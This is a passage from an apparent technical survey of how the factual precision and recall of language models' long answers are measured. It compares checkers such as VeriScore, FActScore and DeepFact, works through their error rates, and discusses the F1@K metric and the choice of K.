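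Chen and colleagues used VeriScore's original extractor and checker, with a separate Google search for each claim. Jafari and colleagues followed VeriScore's approach to extraction but retrieved one set of documents per question, mainly from Wikipedia, and checked every claim in the answer against that set. They don't report how many documents they retrieved or which model checked the claims.

The number of claims probably explains little of the gap. Chen and colleagues found 10.3 supported claims per answer, which at 25.9 percent precision implies about 40 claims in total. Jafari and colleagues' published ratios imply about 36 claims per answer, about three of them supported. These estimates are rough because they combine averages, but they suggest that the two studies extracted similar numbers of claims and differed mainly in how many they judged supported.

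The evidence source could explain most of the difference. Amatya and colleagues checked the same claims from the same model's biographies twice with the same checker, once using web search and once using the subject's Wikipedia article. The comparison covers 489 of the prompts in a larger set from the FActScore project. Precision was 35.1 percent with web search and 14.0 percent with Wikipedia. The Wikipedia passages supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search supported, while web search supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did.

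| Study | People | Evidence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amatya and colleagues | 489 | Web search for each claim | 35.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 183 | Web search for each claim | 25.9% |
| Amatya and colleagues | 489 | Passages from the subject's Wikipedia article | 14.0% |
| Jafari and colleagues | 183 | One retrieved set per question, mainly from Wikipedia | 8.0% |

If switching to Wikipedia reduced Chen and colleagues' 25.9 percent by the same proportion, it would fall to about 10 percent, close to the 8.0 percent that Jafari and colleagues report. The switch is therefore a plausible explanation for the gap, but the published results don't separate its effect from other possible causes. Searching once per question could leave many claims without relevant evidence, and a stricter checker could reject more of them. The answers themselves may also differ, since each study generated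 its own.

The remaining gap of about 2 points is also too small to interpret. Amatya et al. and Chen et al. both used VeriScore with web search, yet their scores for the same model differ by 9 points. The two studies used different sets of people, and their search results and checkers may also have differed.

### Support and truth

Min and colleagues define precision relative to a source because sources often conflict, and because they think the standard should be a source the user considers reliable. This lets readers check the verdicts. For example, anyone who doubts that Teixeira became a citizen in 2020 can open the same article and see whether the label follows from it.

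The obvious objection is that readers care whether an answer is true, for example whether the dose of a medicine is right, and not whether a particular website mentions it. The Llama results strengthen this objection, because precision fell from 35.1 to 14.0 percent without any change in the answers. Another problem is that developers train language models on Wikipedia, so a model can repeat a mistake from Wikipedia, and a checker that uses Wikipedia will then count the mistake as supported.

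A defender of source-relative support can reply that nobody can grade truth without evidence. An annotator who marks a claim as "true" also relies on a source, even if only memory. Naming the source lets others examine it or choose a better one. Min and colleagues suggest news articles as sources for recent events and scientific literature for research findings.

A third label also lets us estimate how much of an answer is true. In the example with ten claims, if the source and the checker are right about the other seven, between 60 and 90 percent are true, depending on the three undecided ones. If 57 percent of the undecided claims were true, as in the FactBench check, the figure would be about 77 percent. But the 57 percent rate comes from four models from 2024 and may not apply to others.

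The reply justifies using a named source, but it doesn't justify assuming that 60 percent precision means 60 percent of the claims are true. A ranking of models may also change with another source. Amatya and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B with the method of Chen and colleagues, for about a tenth of the original number of steps. With web search as the evidence, the trained version scored 34.2 percent, slightly below the untrained model's 35.1 percent. With Wikipedia as the evidence, it scored significantly higher than the untrained model.

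## How accurate are automatic checkers?

Min and colleagues wanted to score 6,500 biographies written by 12 models and by people. Human checking would have cost $26,000 at the 2023 price of about $4 per biography. Developers repeat such tests with every new model, so a language model now does most of the checking, and its mistakes affect the score.

### How a checker reaches a verdict

FActScore's automatic version uses a search system to retrieve five passages from the subject's Wikipedia page for each claim. The checker receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", in that order, and its answer is the verdict. The software averages the verdicts in the same way as human labels.

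Most mistakes begin with retrieval. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from a checker based on ChatGPT, and in 21 of them the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. To reject a false film credit, for example, a checker may have to read the whole page and notice that the film isn't mentioned. In five cases, ChatGPT gave the wrong verdict because of other passages, and gave the right one when it saw only the relevant passage. In only one case did it simply misread the right passage.

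Associations a checker has learned can also override the evidence. A smaller checker, based on Meta's LLaMA model, accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, although Wikipedia calls him a Canadian architect. Min and colleagues attribute the error to an association between names and nationalities, so they added a second test. It hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates how likely that word is, given the source text. The combined checker accepts a claim only if it passes both tests.

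### Good averages from worse verdicts

A checker's accuracy can be measured by how often it judges single claims correctly and by how close its average comes to the human average. The table gives both measures for the three systems in the 2023 human study. The figure in brackets is an F1 score for finding unsupported claims, which is high only if the checker flags most of them and few supported claims.

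| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 47.6% (87.5) | 65.1% (80.2) | 72.3% (65.8) |
| LLaMA with retrieval and the word test | 41.1% (83.2) | 58.7% (70.5) | 61.6% (53.3) |
| ChatGPT without retrieval | 82.1% (40.0) | 90.1% (25.4) | 74.8% (25.4) |

ChatGPT with retrieval judged single claims from all three systems better than the LLaMA combination did. But most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, so its averages for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were 5.1 and 6.8 points too high. The LLaMA combination made more mistakes, but they went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so its averages were off by only 1.4 and 0.4 points.

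Suppose an answer has 100 claims, 60 of them supported. One checker accepts all 60 and also 10 of the unsupported ones, so it makes 10 mistakes and reports a precision of 70 percent. A second checker rejects 12 supported claims and accepts 12 unsupported ones. It makes 24 mistakes, but they cancel out in the total, so it reports the correct precision of 60 percent.

Whether a checker's wrong rejections and wrong acceptances cancel out depends on the mix of claims. On PerplexityAI's biographies, the LLaMA combination's score was 9.9 points too low. PerplexityAI had more supported claims for the checker to reject wrongly and fewer unsupported ones for it to accept wrongly, which probably explains much of the change. The paper's headline error of less than 2 points comes from using the best checker for each system, and nobody can pick that checker without the human scores.

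The last row of the table shows why one average is not enough to judge a checker. Without retrieval, ChatGPT came within 3.3 points of the human score for PerplexityAI, yet it was no better than random guessing at finding the unsupported claims.

Both checkers with retrieval ranked the three systems correctly, and their scores for the 12 models and the human biographies had a correlation of 0.99. However, the three systems were more than 10 points apart, which makes them easy to rank.

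### The bias in a measured score

Three numbers determine the score that a checker will report, on average. Let *p* be the true precision, meaning the share of claims that the source really supports. Let *s* be the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. Supported claims then contribute *ps* to the measured score *m*, and unsupported claims contribute (1 − *p*)*f*:

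$$m = ps + (1-p)f$$

A checker with *s* = 0.97 and *f* = 0.30 would report these scores:

| True precision | Measured score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 63.5% |
| 80% | 83.6% |
| 95% | 93.7% |
| 98% | 95.7% |
| 100% | 97.0% |

The same checker overestimates the precision of weak models and underestimates that of strong ones. The two errors cancel out when true precision is *p* = *f* / (1 − *s* + *f*), which is 90.9 percent here. Above that point, the supported claims that the checker wrongly rejects, though only 3 percent of all supported claims, outnumber the unsupported claims it accepts.

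When a model makes few errors, most of the errors a checker reports can be the checker's own mistakes. Suppose a model with a true precision of 98 percent makes 1,000 claims. The checker rejects 14 of the 20 unsupported claims and about 29 of the 980 supported ones, so roughly two thirds of the claims it rejects are actually supported.

Anyone who knows *s* and *f* can solve the equation for the true precision:

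$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With the values above, a measured 94 percent becomes (0.94 − 0.30) / 0.67, or 95.5 percent. A measured 98 percent becomes 101.5 percent, which is impossible. Unless chance variation explains it, such a result means the assumed *s* or *f* is wrong for that model.

For scores near 100 percent, the correction depends mostly on *s*. In the first example, the corrected score would be 97.0 percent if *s* were 0.96 instead of 0.97, and 94.1 percent if it were 0.98. Raising *f* from 0.20 to 0.40 lowers the corrected score only from 96.1 to 94.7 percent. Estimating *s* to within one percentage point takes human labels on about 1,100 supported claims, even if the claims are independent and the labels are perfect.

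If *s* and *f* are the same for two models, the checker multiplies the gap between their precision scores by *s* − *f*, which shrinks the gap but keeps the order. The order can flip when *f* differs. Suppose model A has a true precision of 96 percent and its errors are outright inventions, so the checker accepts 20 percent of its unsupported claims. Model B has a true precision of 95 percent, but its errors are near misses, such as a date one year off, and the checker accepts 60 percent of them. If the checker accepts 97 percent of both models' supported claims (*s* = 0.97), it measures A's precision as 93.9 percent and B's as 95.2 percent.

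Differences in *s* are a bigger problem for strong models. If the checker accepts 98 percent of one strong model's supported claims but only 96 percent of another's, their scores will differ by almost 2 points even when their true precision is equal. This could happen if the second model covers more obscure facts.

### Error rates in recent tests

An *f* of 0.30 is optimistic for many existing checkers. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured *f* on 6,954 human-labelled claims from FaStFact-Bench. Five existing methods that search for evidence accepted between 36 percent (VeriFastScore) and 66 percent (SAFE) of the unsupported claims. Without search, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42 percent and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, accepted 90 percent. These rates are approximate because the researchers matched each method's claims to the human-labelled ones by similarity of wording.

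Wang and colleagues reported both *s* and *f* for several versions of their checker, ElementCheck. They used sentences from the same collection rather than single claims. Their accuracy figures imply that about 81 percent of the sentences were supported, so the formula gives the score each version would report.

| Version | *s* | *f* | Accuracy on single sentences | Implied score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
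| GPT-4o-mini, one round of search | 94.5% | 83.9% | 79.3% | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a second search for unsettled parts | 88.9% | 48.0% | 81.7% | 81% |
| GPT-5.1, with a second search for unsettled parts | 75.0% | 28.9% | 74.2% | 66% |

The two GPT-4o-mini versions differ by less than 3 points in accuracy on single sentences, but the scores they would produce differ by 11 points. The version with a second search matches the true score because its errors cancel out. It accepts almost half of the unsupported sentences, but it also rejects 11 percent of the supported ones, which are far more numerous. GPT-5.1, the stronger model, catches the most unsupported sentences, but its score would be 15 points too low because it rejects a quarter of the sentences that annotators labeled as supported. Either it is too strict or some of those labels are wrong.

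### OpenAI's validation of its grader

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares an automatic grader with people. The grader, a language model with web access, extracts claims from answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use and marks major and minor errors. People judged the same claims independently and agreed with the grader on 75 percent of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had, which gave the company confidence in the grader.

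The inspection is good evidence that the human labels were not a reliable standard and that the grader catches errors people miss, but it doesn't show how accurate the grader is. If the grader was right whenever it agreed with the people and in 80 percent of the disagreements, it would have judged 95 percent of the claims correctly. Its 5 percent error rate would then be as large as that of a model with 95 percent precision. The inspection also didn't cover claims that both the grader and the people got wrong.

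An agreement rate also can't be split into *s* and *f*, and it depends on the mix of claims. If 5 percent of the claims in a sample are wrong, a grader that accepts every claim will agree with perfect annotators 95 percent of the time. The 75 percent figure therefore can't be used in the correction formula.

The validation matters less for comparing two models than for measuring either model's absolute score, provided the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on both. In that case, its false alarms add about the same number of errors to each model's count, which makes the relative improvement look smaller than it is.

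OpenAI used a different procedure for the public LongFact and FActScore prompts. Its o3 model listed the relevant claims in an answer, and another instance of o3 checked them in batches of 10 with a web browser, marking each as true, false or unsure. The 75 percent figure doesn't apply to this procedure. Here o3 graded its own answers as well as those of the GPT-5 models. If it had some of the same misconceptions when grading as when answering, *f* would be higher for its own answers, which would overstate o3's accuracy and understate GPT-5's advantage. The browser reduces this risk, but the grader could still misread the evidence in the same way.

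### Faster checkers

Checking every claim separately is slow. For a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 more model calls to reach the verdicts. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) developed a faster method, *VeriFastScore*, which searches the web once for each sentence and gives all the results, about 4,000 tokens of text, to a small model that lists and labels the claims in a single call. They trained this model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, on VeriScore's output. They report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, but their published average times, about 104 seconds per answer for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, give a ratio of 4.5.

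VeriFastScore's scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 for the average scores of 12 models. The two methods agree less well on single claims. Of the claims that VeriScore found, VeriFastScore gave the same label to 66 percent, gave a different label to 18 percent, and missed 15 percent. When both methods found a claim, they labeled it differently about one time in five. These figures measure how closely the faster method reproduces the slower one's results, including its errors. In the only human check, the paper's first author reviewed 401 claims from 21 answers and found no invented claims, but found that claims were missing in 29 percent of the answers.

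*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of web searches. Its extractor reads several sentences at a time and gives each claim a provisional label using only what the model learned in training. If the label is definite and the model assigns it a high enough probability, the method skips the search. For the other claims, it fetches whole web pages, because the short search snippets that earlier methods use often omit the relevant passage.

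They tested the method on FaStFact-Bench, their own collection of 400 questions and answers with human labels. The scores below combine precision with an estimate of recall.

| Method | Score | Difference from the human score of 0.792 | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaStfact | 0.780 | −0.012 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | +0.107 | 22,848 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | +0.168 | 49,622 |

VeriScore and SAFE both gave scores that were too high, as their high values of *f* would predict. FaStfact's average was nearly perfect partly because errors cancelled out here too. Its score was 0.155 too high on biographies and 0.115 too low on HelloBench, a set of prompts for long texts. Wang and colleagues later ran FaStfact and VeriScore with GPT-4o-mini on sentences from the same collection. FaStfact had a balanced accuracy of 65 percent at separating supported sentences from the rest, and VeriScore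 had 74 percent. VeriScore would therefore be more useful to someone who wants to know which sentence is wrong, even though its average score was less accurate.

Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, EAVer, to cut searches further by grouping claims about the same subject, searching only when its confidence is low, and reusing the results for the rest of the group. It needed about 3 searches per answer, compared with 16 for VeriFastScore and 107 for SAFE. Its *f* on FaStFact-Bench was 36 percent, about the same as VeriFastScore's.

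Both FaStfact and EAVer rely on the model correctly identifying which claims need evidence, and EAVer's record is mixed. On a separate test set, its verdicts were correct for 85 percent of high-confidence claims, 80 percent of low-confidence claims and only 67 percent of those in between. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the middle group contains claims that look deceptively familiar. For the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922, a search finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which a checker can easily confuse.

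### Sharing evidence between claims

Most checkers judge a claim only against the passages retrieved for that claim. A passage retrieved to check someone's birthplace may also confirm their profession, but the checker won't use it to check the profession. FactReasoner, a probabilistic method by Marinescu and colleagues, can compare every claim with every passage retrieved for the whole answer.

Marinescu and colleagues tested this on 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels, using Llama 3.1 70B and Wikipedia.

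| Method | F1 on single claims | Average error per biography | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's checking instructions | 0.73 | 16 points | 59% |
| FactReasoner, each claim with its own passages | 0.71 | 23 points | 42% |
| FactReasoner, each claim with all passages | 0.83 | 11 points | 60% |

The improvement comes from sharing the evidence, since without shared evidence the probabilistic method did worse than FActScore's instructions. The improvement barely shows in the overall averages. FActScore's 59 percent and FactReasoner's 60 percent are both close to the human figure of 62 percent, even though FActScore's errors on individual biographies were about one and a half times as large as FactReasoner's.

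Four other sets of prompts had no human labels, so the researchers could compare the methods' scores but not their accuracy. With Google results for the AskHistorians questions, FActScore's instructions gave a score of 82 percent and FactReasoner gave 76 percent, and either could be closer to the truth. Sharing passages among claims also takes a lot of computation. A biography with 31 claims and three passages for each could need up to 2,883 comparisons, while FActScore's instructions need 31 model calls. Removing duplicate passages reduces the number of comparisons.

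### Errors in expert labels

All these tests treat human labels as correct. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on research reports written by AI systems that search the web. PhD-level specialists each proposed questions in a field where they had published, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the claims to be labelled. Most were sentences from the reports, altered to introduce an error such as a reversed cause or a missing qualification.

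Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8 percent of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Because 120 of the claims were false, calling all of them unsupported would have scored 84 percent. This means the experts accepted between 28 and 47 percent of the false claims, which overlaps with the values of *f* for automatic checkers. The rate for short biographies is probably much lower, because the altered sentences were designed to be hard to spot and checking one claim in such a report can take hours.

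The experts did far better when they judged a checker's evidence. When an automatic checker disagreed with the current label, it presented its evidence, and the expert decided whether to change the label. After three rounds with increasingly strong checkers, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9 percent. In the first round, the experts adopted the checker's correct verdict on 32 claims they had got wrong, rejected 19 incorrect verdicts and accepted 4 incorrect ones. The three rounds took about a third of the experts' total time.

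Huang and colleagues then used the revised labels to test checkers on 621 claims. SAFE was right on 55.9 percent and VeriScore on 52.5 percent. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them. It was right on 83.4 percent with GPT-4.1 and 87.2 percent with GPT-5. The labels may favour DeepFact-Eval, because earlier versions of them had gone through rounds in which experts reviewed its arguments. With GPT-4.1 it costs $1.16 per claim, about ten times what it cost in 2023 to have people check a claim in a biography. Checking related claims in groups of ten cuts the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowers accuracy to 76.3 percent.

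SAFE's errors on these reports were in the opposite direction from those on FaStFact-Bench. It accepted only 41 percent of the supported claims, because the evidence was often spread across a long document and the search snippets didn't contain it. The published figures imply that SAFE would have reported about 33 percent of the claims as supported, when about 61 percent were. Values of *s* and *f* from one kind of text therefore can't be used to correct scores on another.

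Wrong labels can also make a good checker look worse than it is. DeepFact-Eval initially agreed with 84.6 percent of the labels in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and 82.0 percent in Factcheck-Bench, a collection of claims from model answers. After Huang and colleagues re-examined the disagreements, they estimated its accuracy at 94.7 and 93.0 percent. But re-examining only the disagreements can only raise the estimate, because it misses claims that the checker and the original annotators both got wrong. OpenAI's inspection of its grader has the same limitation. Checking a random sample of the agreements would help to find these shared errors.

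## How does recall differ, and how does F1@K combine the two?

Even a perfect checker can judge only the claims an answer makes. To measure factual recall, a grader also needs to know what the answer should have said. Suppose an editor reads the encyclopedia article on Agnes Tolland, the invented botanist, and lists ten facts that a short biography should include. The table compares that list with the biography that claimed she studied in Glasgow.

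| Statements | In the answer | Supported by the article | On the editor's list | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1902, died in 1971, was a botanist, described two species of alpine moss | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Was Scottish | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Studied in Glasgow, won the Harcourt Medal in 1954, spent her last years in Norway | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Studied in Edinburgh, won the Harcourt Medal in 1945, wrote a guide to Highland mosses, ran a herbarium, led an expedition to Iceland, taught at a school in Perth | No | Yes | Yes | 6 |

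As before, the answer's precision is 5/8, or 62.5 percent. It contains four of the ten listed facts, so its recall is 40 percent. The wrong date for the medal lowers both scores because it adds an unsupported claim and leaves a listed fact missing. The claim about the move to Norway lowers only precision.

The two fractions have different numerators, five and four, because the editor didn't list Tolland's nationality. The numerators would be equal only if every supported claim matched exactly one listed fact and no two claims matched the same fact. If the editor had merged the two dates into one entry, "lived from 1902 to 1971", the answer would need two claims to cover it. The numerator for precision would still be five, but the numerator for recall would be three. *LongRecall* (2025) allows for such cases by counting a fact as covered if one or more claims together express it.

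The difference also appears in the formal definitions that He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, use. If *C* is the list of required facts and *C′* the list of claims in the answer, then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|\{x \in C' : x \text{ has a match in } C\}|}{|C'|} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|\{x \in C : x \text{ has a match in } C'\}|}{|C|}$$

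The first numerator counts claims and the second counts facts. In this study the two counts are usually close, because the researchers give the model a list of facts without duplicates and ask for a text that contains all of them and nothing else. The same list is the evidence source, so a claim is supported only if it is on the list. But an answer that repeats one fact in two wordings can still add two to the first numerator and only one to the second.

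None of the models that He and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, achieved perfect precision and recall on more than 30 percent of the texts, even though the facts were in the prompt.

### Why recall is harder to measure

A grader can measure precision by taking each claim in an answer and searching for evidence. Recall is harder to measure because the grader must know which facts the answer left out, and most questions don't come with a list of required facts.

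In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) define ideal recall as the share of the correct and relevant facts expected in a high-quality answer that a response includes, but they say nobody can define this complete set of facts for open-ended questions. Jafari and colleagues point out that the right set also varies with the question, the level of detail requested and the reader's needs. A child doing homework and a historian could ask the same question about Mary I and need very different answers.

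Matching an answer to a list of reference facts is also harder than checking single claims, because any combination of claims could in principle cover a given fact. An answer with 20 claims has more than a million combinations. Some researchers still compile reference facts for each question, but many others use a shortcut that needs no list.

### The F1@K formula

The shortcut is to choose a number, *K*, and treat any answer with at least *K* supported claims as complete. Song and colleagues adopted it from SAFE for VeriScore. If *S* is the number of supported claims in an answer and *T* the total number of claims, precision is *P* = *S*/*T* and the recall estimate is

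$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)$$

F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

If the answer has no supported claims, F1@K is zero. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values than the ordinary average is, so high precision can't make up for very low recall.

Suppose answer A has 20 claims, 19 of them supported, and answer B has 60 claims, 51 of them supported. A's precision is 95 percent and B's is 85 percent.

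| | A: 19 of 20 supported | B: 51 of 60 supported |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Recall at *K* = 64 | 19/64 = 0.30 | 51/64 = 0.80 |
| F1@64 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Recall at *K* = 19 | 1 | 1 |
| F1@19 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

B scores much higher than A at *K* = 64, but A scores higher at *K* = 19, where both answers count as complete and their scores differ only because of precision.

Substituting *S*/*T* for precision gives a simpler form of the score:

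$$F_1@K = \begin{cases} \dfrac{2S}{T + K} & \text{if } S \le K \\[2ex] \dfrac{2S}{T + S} & \text{if } S > K \end{cases}$$

B scores 0.919 for any *K* up to 51, and this form gives A a score of 38/(20 + *K*) once *K* exceeds 19. The ranking therefore changes between *K* = 21, where A is ahead with 0.927, and *K* = 22, where A is behind with 0.905.

The simpler form also shows that when an answer has fewer than *K* supported claims, adding another claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current F1@K. At *K* = 64, A would gain from any claim with a better than 23 percent chance. At *K* = 19, where A already has full recall, the chance would have to be above 95 percent. A higher *K* therefore favours guessing over stopping early.

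Song and colleagues found a similar reversal in 2024 when they tested 16 models on 50 LongFact questions, with *K* set to 32. A November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had the highest precision, at 90.8 percent, but ranked thirteenth on F1@K, with 64.7. GPT-4o ranked first on F1@K, with 86.7, although its precision was lower, at 85.4 percent. The GPT-3.5 answers averaged about 10 sentences and the GPT-4o answers about 26.

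VeriScore computes F1@K for each answer and then averages the results, so readers can't calculate a model's score from its average precision and recall. For the GPT-3.5 version, the harmonic mean of those two averages is 69.5, while the average F1@K is 64.7.

### How researchers choose K

Song and colleagues set *K* separately for each prompt set, using the median number of claims extracted per answer across all models. Marinescu and colleagues also use the median claim count, as does *FactCorrector*. Amatya and colleagues use medians from an earlier group of models, while Li and colleagues use round numbers. The resulting values of *K* differ even for prompts of the same kind.

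| Prompts | Song and colleagues | Marinescu and colleagues | Amatya and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 26 | 32 | 20 | – |
| AskHistorians | 21 | 22 | – | – |
| ELI5 (explanations for laypeople) | 21 | 21 | – | – |
| Continuations of recent non-fiction books | 24 | 23 | – | – |
| LongFact | 32 | 25 | – | 64 |

Because of these differences, a biography with 20 supported claims out of 25 would score 0.89 with Amatya and colleagues' *K*, 0.78 with Song and colleagues' and 0.70 with Marinescu and colleagues'. For AskHistorians, the two values of *K* differ by only one, but this reverses the order of answers A and B.

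When *K* is the median number of all claims, it includes unsupported ones. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore but describes *K* as the median number of supported claims, which makes full recall easier to reach. Suppose a typical biography has 26 claims, 13 of them supported. With *K* = 26, its recall and F1@K are both 0.5. With *K* = 13, its recall is 1 and its F1@K is 0.67. The two definitions differ most on prompts where models make the most errors.

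If an answer has *K* claims, then *S*/*K* equals *S*/*T*, so recall, precision and F1@K are all equal. When *K* is the median claim count and all the answers are about that long, F1@K therefore adds little to precision. In the tests by Marinescu and colleagues, one model wrote all the answers to each prompt set, and the same answers determined *K*. One checker gave a precision of 0.60 and an F1@K of 0.59 on biographies, and another gave 0.82 and 0.80 on AskHistorians. F1@K is more informative when models write answers of very different lengths, but the choice of *K* then also has more influence on their ranking.

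### Objections to a fixed K

Using a single *K* for a whole prompt set assumes that every question in it needs the same number of facts. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this penalises short, direct answers when other models add background information. This happened in their results on FreshQA, whose questions mostly need short answers. A June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 wrote 1.7 sentences on average, with a precision of 68.4 percent. OLMo-7B, a small open model, wrote 3.6 sentences with a precision of 46.1 percent. With *K* set to 4, OLMo-7B scored 49.2 and GPT-3.5 scored 44.9. Someone who asks a simple question would probably prefer one correct sentence to four sentences with several errors.

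A median-based *K* also depends on which models researchers test. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers, which is more than most of the training methods in their comparison changed it. Adding several models that give long answers raises *K* and lowers the recall of every short answer. Scores from different years therefore aren't comparable unless researchers keep *K* fixed. Jafari and colleagues call the approach "inherently brittle", because how models behave can't determine how many facts a good answer needs. If all the models leave out half of what matters, the median will be too low, and an answer can reach a recall of 1 by matching the others.

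F1@K also gives credit for any supported claim, whether or not it matters. In the Mary I example, where the biography omits how she became queen, adding a supported claim about one of her tutors would raise the recall estimate as much as adding the missing fact. Irrelevant claims are common. For each training method that produced long answers, Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies.

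To see how much these claims contribute, the researchers had a language model filter them out. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without extra training.

| Prompts | Supported claims per answer | After filtering | F1@K | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (*K* = 20) | 12.0 | 10.6 | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| General fact-seeking instructions (*K* = 19) | 19.9 | 15.9 | 0.615 | 0.500 |

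The true effect is probably smaller. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 99 percent of the filter's decisions to keep a claim, but only 55 percent of its decisions to remove one. A drop half as large would still exceed many of the differences between the trained models in the study.

### K as a preferred length

Li and colleagues define *K* as the number of supported facts that a user wants from a high-quality answer. The best defence of F1@K is that *K* therefore doesn't have to estimate how many facts exist. Someone who wants a quick overview might choose 10, and someone preparing a lecture might choose 64. We should then expect the reversal between answers A and B, because the two readers want different things.

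This defence answers the objection about the tested models if researchers choose *K* in advance and don't calculate it from the answers. It helps less with prompt sets that mix simple and complex questions, since the same person may want 5 facts for a simple question and 50 for a complex one. It also doesn't help with irrelevant claims. Under this interpretation, "recall" is a misleading name, because an answer can have a recall of 1 and still omit the most important fact.

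If *K* represents how many facts a reader wants, a high value strongly favors longer answers. Li and colleagues compared several trained versions of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, on LongFact with *K* = 64. A version trained to judge its own claims had a precision of 71.8 percent and an F1@64 of 0.34. Their own version had a precision of 70.4 percent and an F1@64 of 0.73. Based on their recall, the first gave about 15 supported claims per answer and the second at least 50. A reader who wanted 15 facts would see little difference in accuracy between the two, even though the second version's F1@64 is more than double the first's.

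Researchers could reduce the influence of this choice by publishing *S* and *T* for every answer. Readers could then calculate F1@K for their preferred *K* and see whether the ranking changes.

### Reporting the detail level instead

Chen and colleagues report precision alongside the detail level, the average number of supported claims per answer, instead of using *K*. They argue that a median claim count doesn't reflect how many claims a complete answer would have, and that the number of supported claims is more informative on its own than when divided by a "semi-arbitrary constant". They also object that the recall estimate can exceed 1. VeriScore's published formula caps it at 1, but their main argument doesn't depend on this objection.

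Supported claims are counted rather than words because a model can lengthen an answer with false statements. Answer A has 95 percent precision and 19 supported claims, while answer B has 85 percent precision and 51 supported claims. A reader given both figures for each answer could decide which is better for their purpose.

Separate precision and recall scores can also distinguish kinds of change that a combined score would not. Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with two similar models that answer directly. All four date from 2024 or early 2025, and the figures are averages over six prompt sets.

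| Model | Precision | Detail level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |

QwQ gave more correct information than Qwen 2.5 but also made many more errors, which some readers might accept in exchange for the extra information. DeepSeek-R1 was worse than DeepSeek-V3 on both measures. QwQ's F1@K result would depend on *K*, because a high enough value would give it credit for its extra supported claims. Judging by average results, DeepSeek-R1 would have no such advantage over DeepSeek-V3 at any *K*.

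A raw count shares some of F1@K's weaknesses. It depends on the extractor and can change when the same extractor is run again. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, fewer than half of the answers yielded identical lists of claims. A detail level of 30 is therefore meaningful only when compared with other scores from the same method and prompts.

The count also includes irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and a high detail level but contained almost nothing about Wildes. A model could even do very well on both measures by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in response to every question.

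To catch such answers, Chen and colleagues also report how often GPT-4o prefers a model's answer to a baseline model's. This can expose an answer that misses the point, but it doesn't measure accuracy. In 68 percent of comparisons, GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answer to Qwen 2.5's, even though QwQ's precision was 13 points lower. A preference also doesn't identify the facts that an answer left out. To find those, a grader needs a list of the facts the answer should contain.

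## What do answers leave out when recall is measured against reference facts?

Reference facts are the facts a grader expects an answer to contain. An answer covers a reference fact if it states or clearly implies that fact. Nobody can list every fact an open-ended answer should contain, so *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) measures recall against a chosen collection of texts, which is assumed to contain all the key information.

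Researchers build lists from three kinds of material.

| Material | How it becomes a list | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by people | Extract the claims from several well-rated answers | Includes digressions and each writer's own emphasis |
| Answers by several models | Extract the claims and keep the supported ones | Favours the models that wrote the answers, and misses facts that all of them left out |
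| Retrieved documents | Extract facts, then remove duplicates and irrelevant ones | Depends on the search, and can include details nobody asked about |

Removing duplicates takes a lot of computation. Dejl and colleagues' most detailed method compares each claim in the answer with each relevant fact in the texts, and the facts with one another, in both directions. An answer with 30 claims and texts with 100 relevant facts would need 15,900 comparisons. Simply asking a model which facts are missing worked surprisingly well in their tests, but it was less robust and its results were harder to interpret.

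### FactRBench

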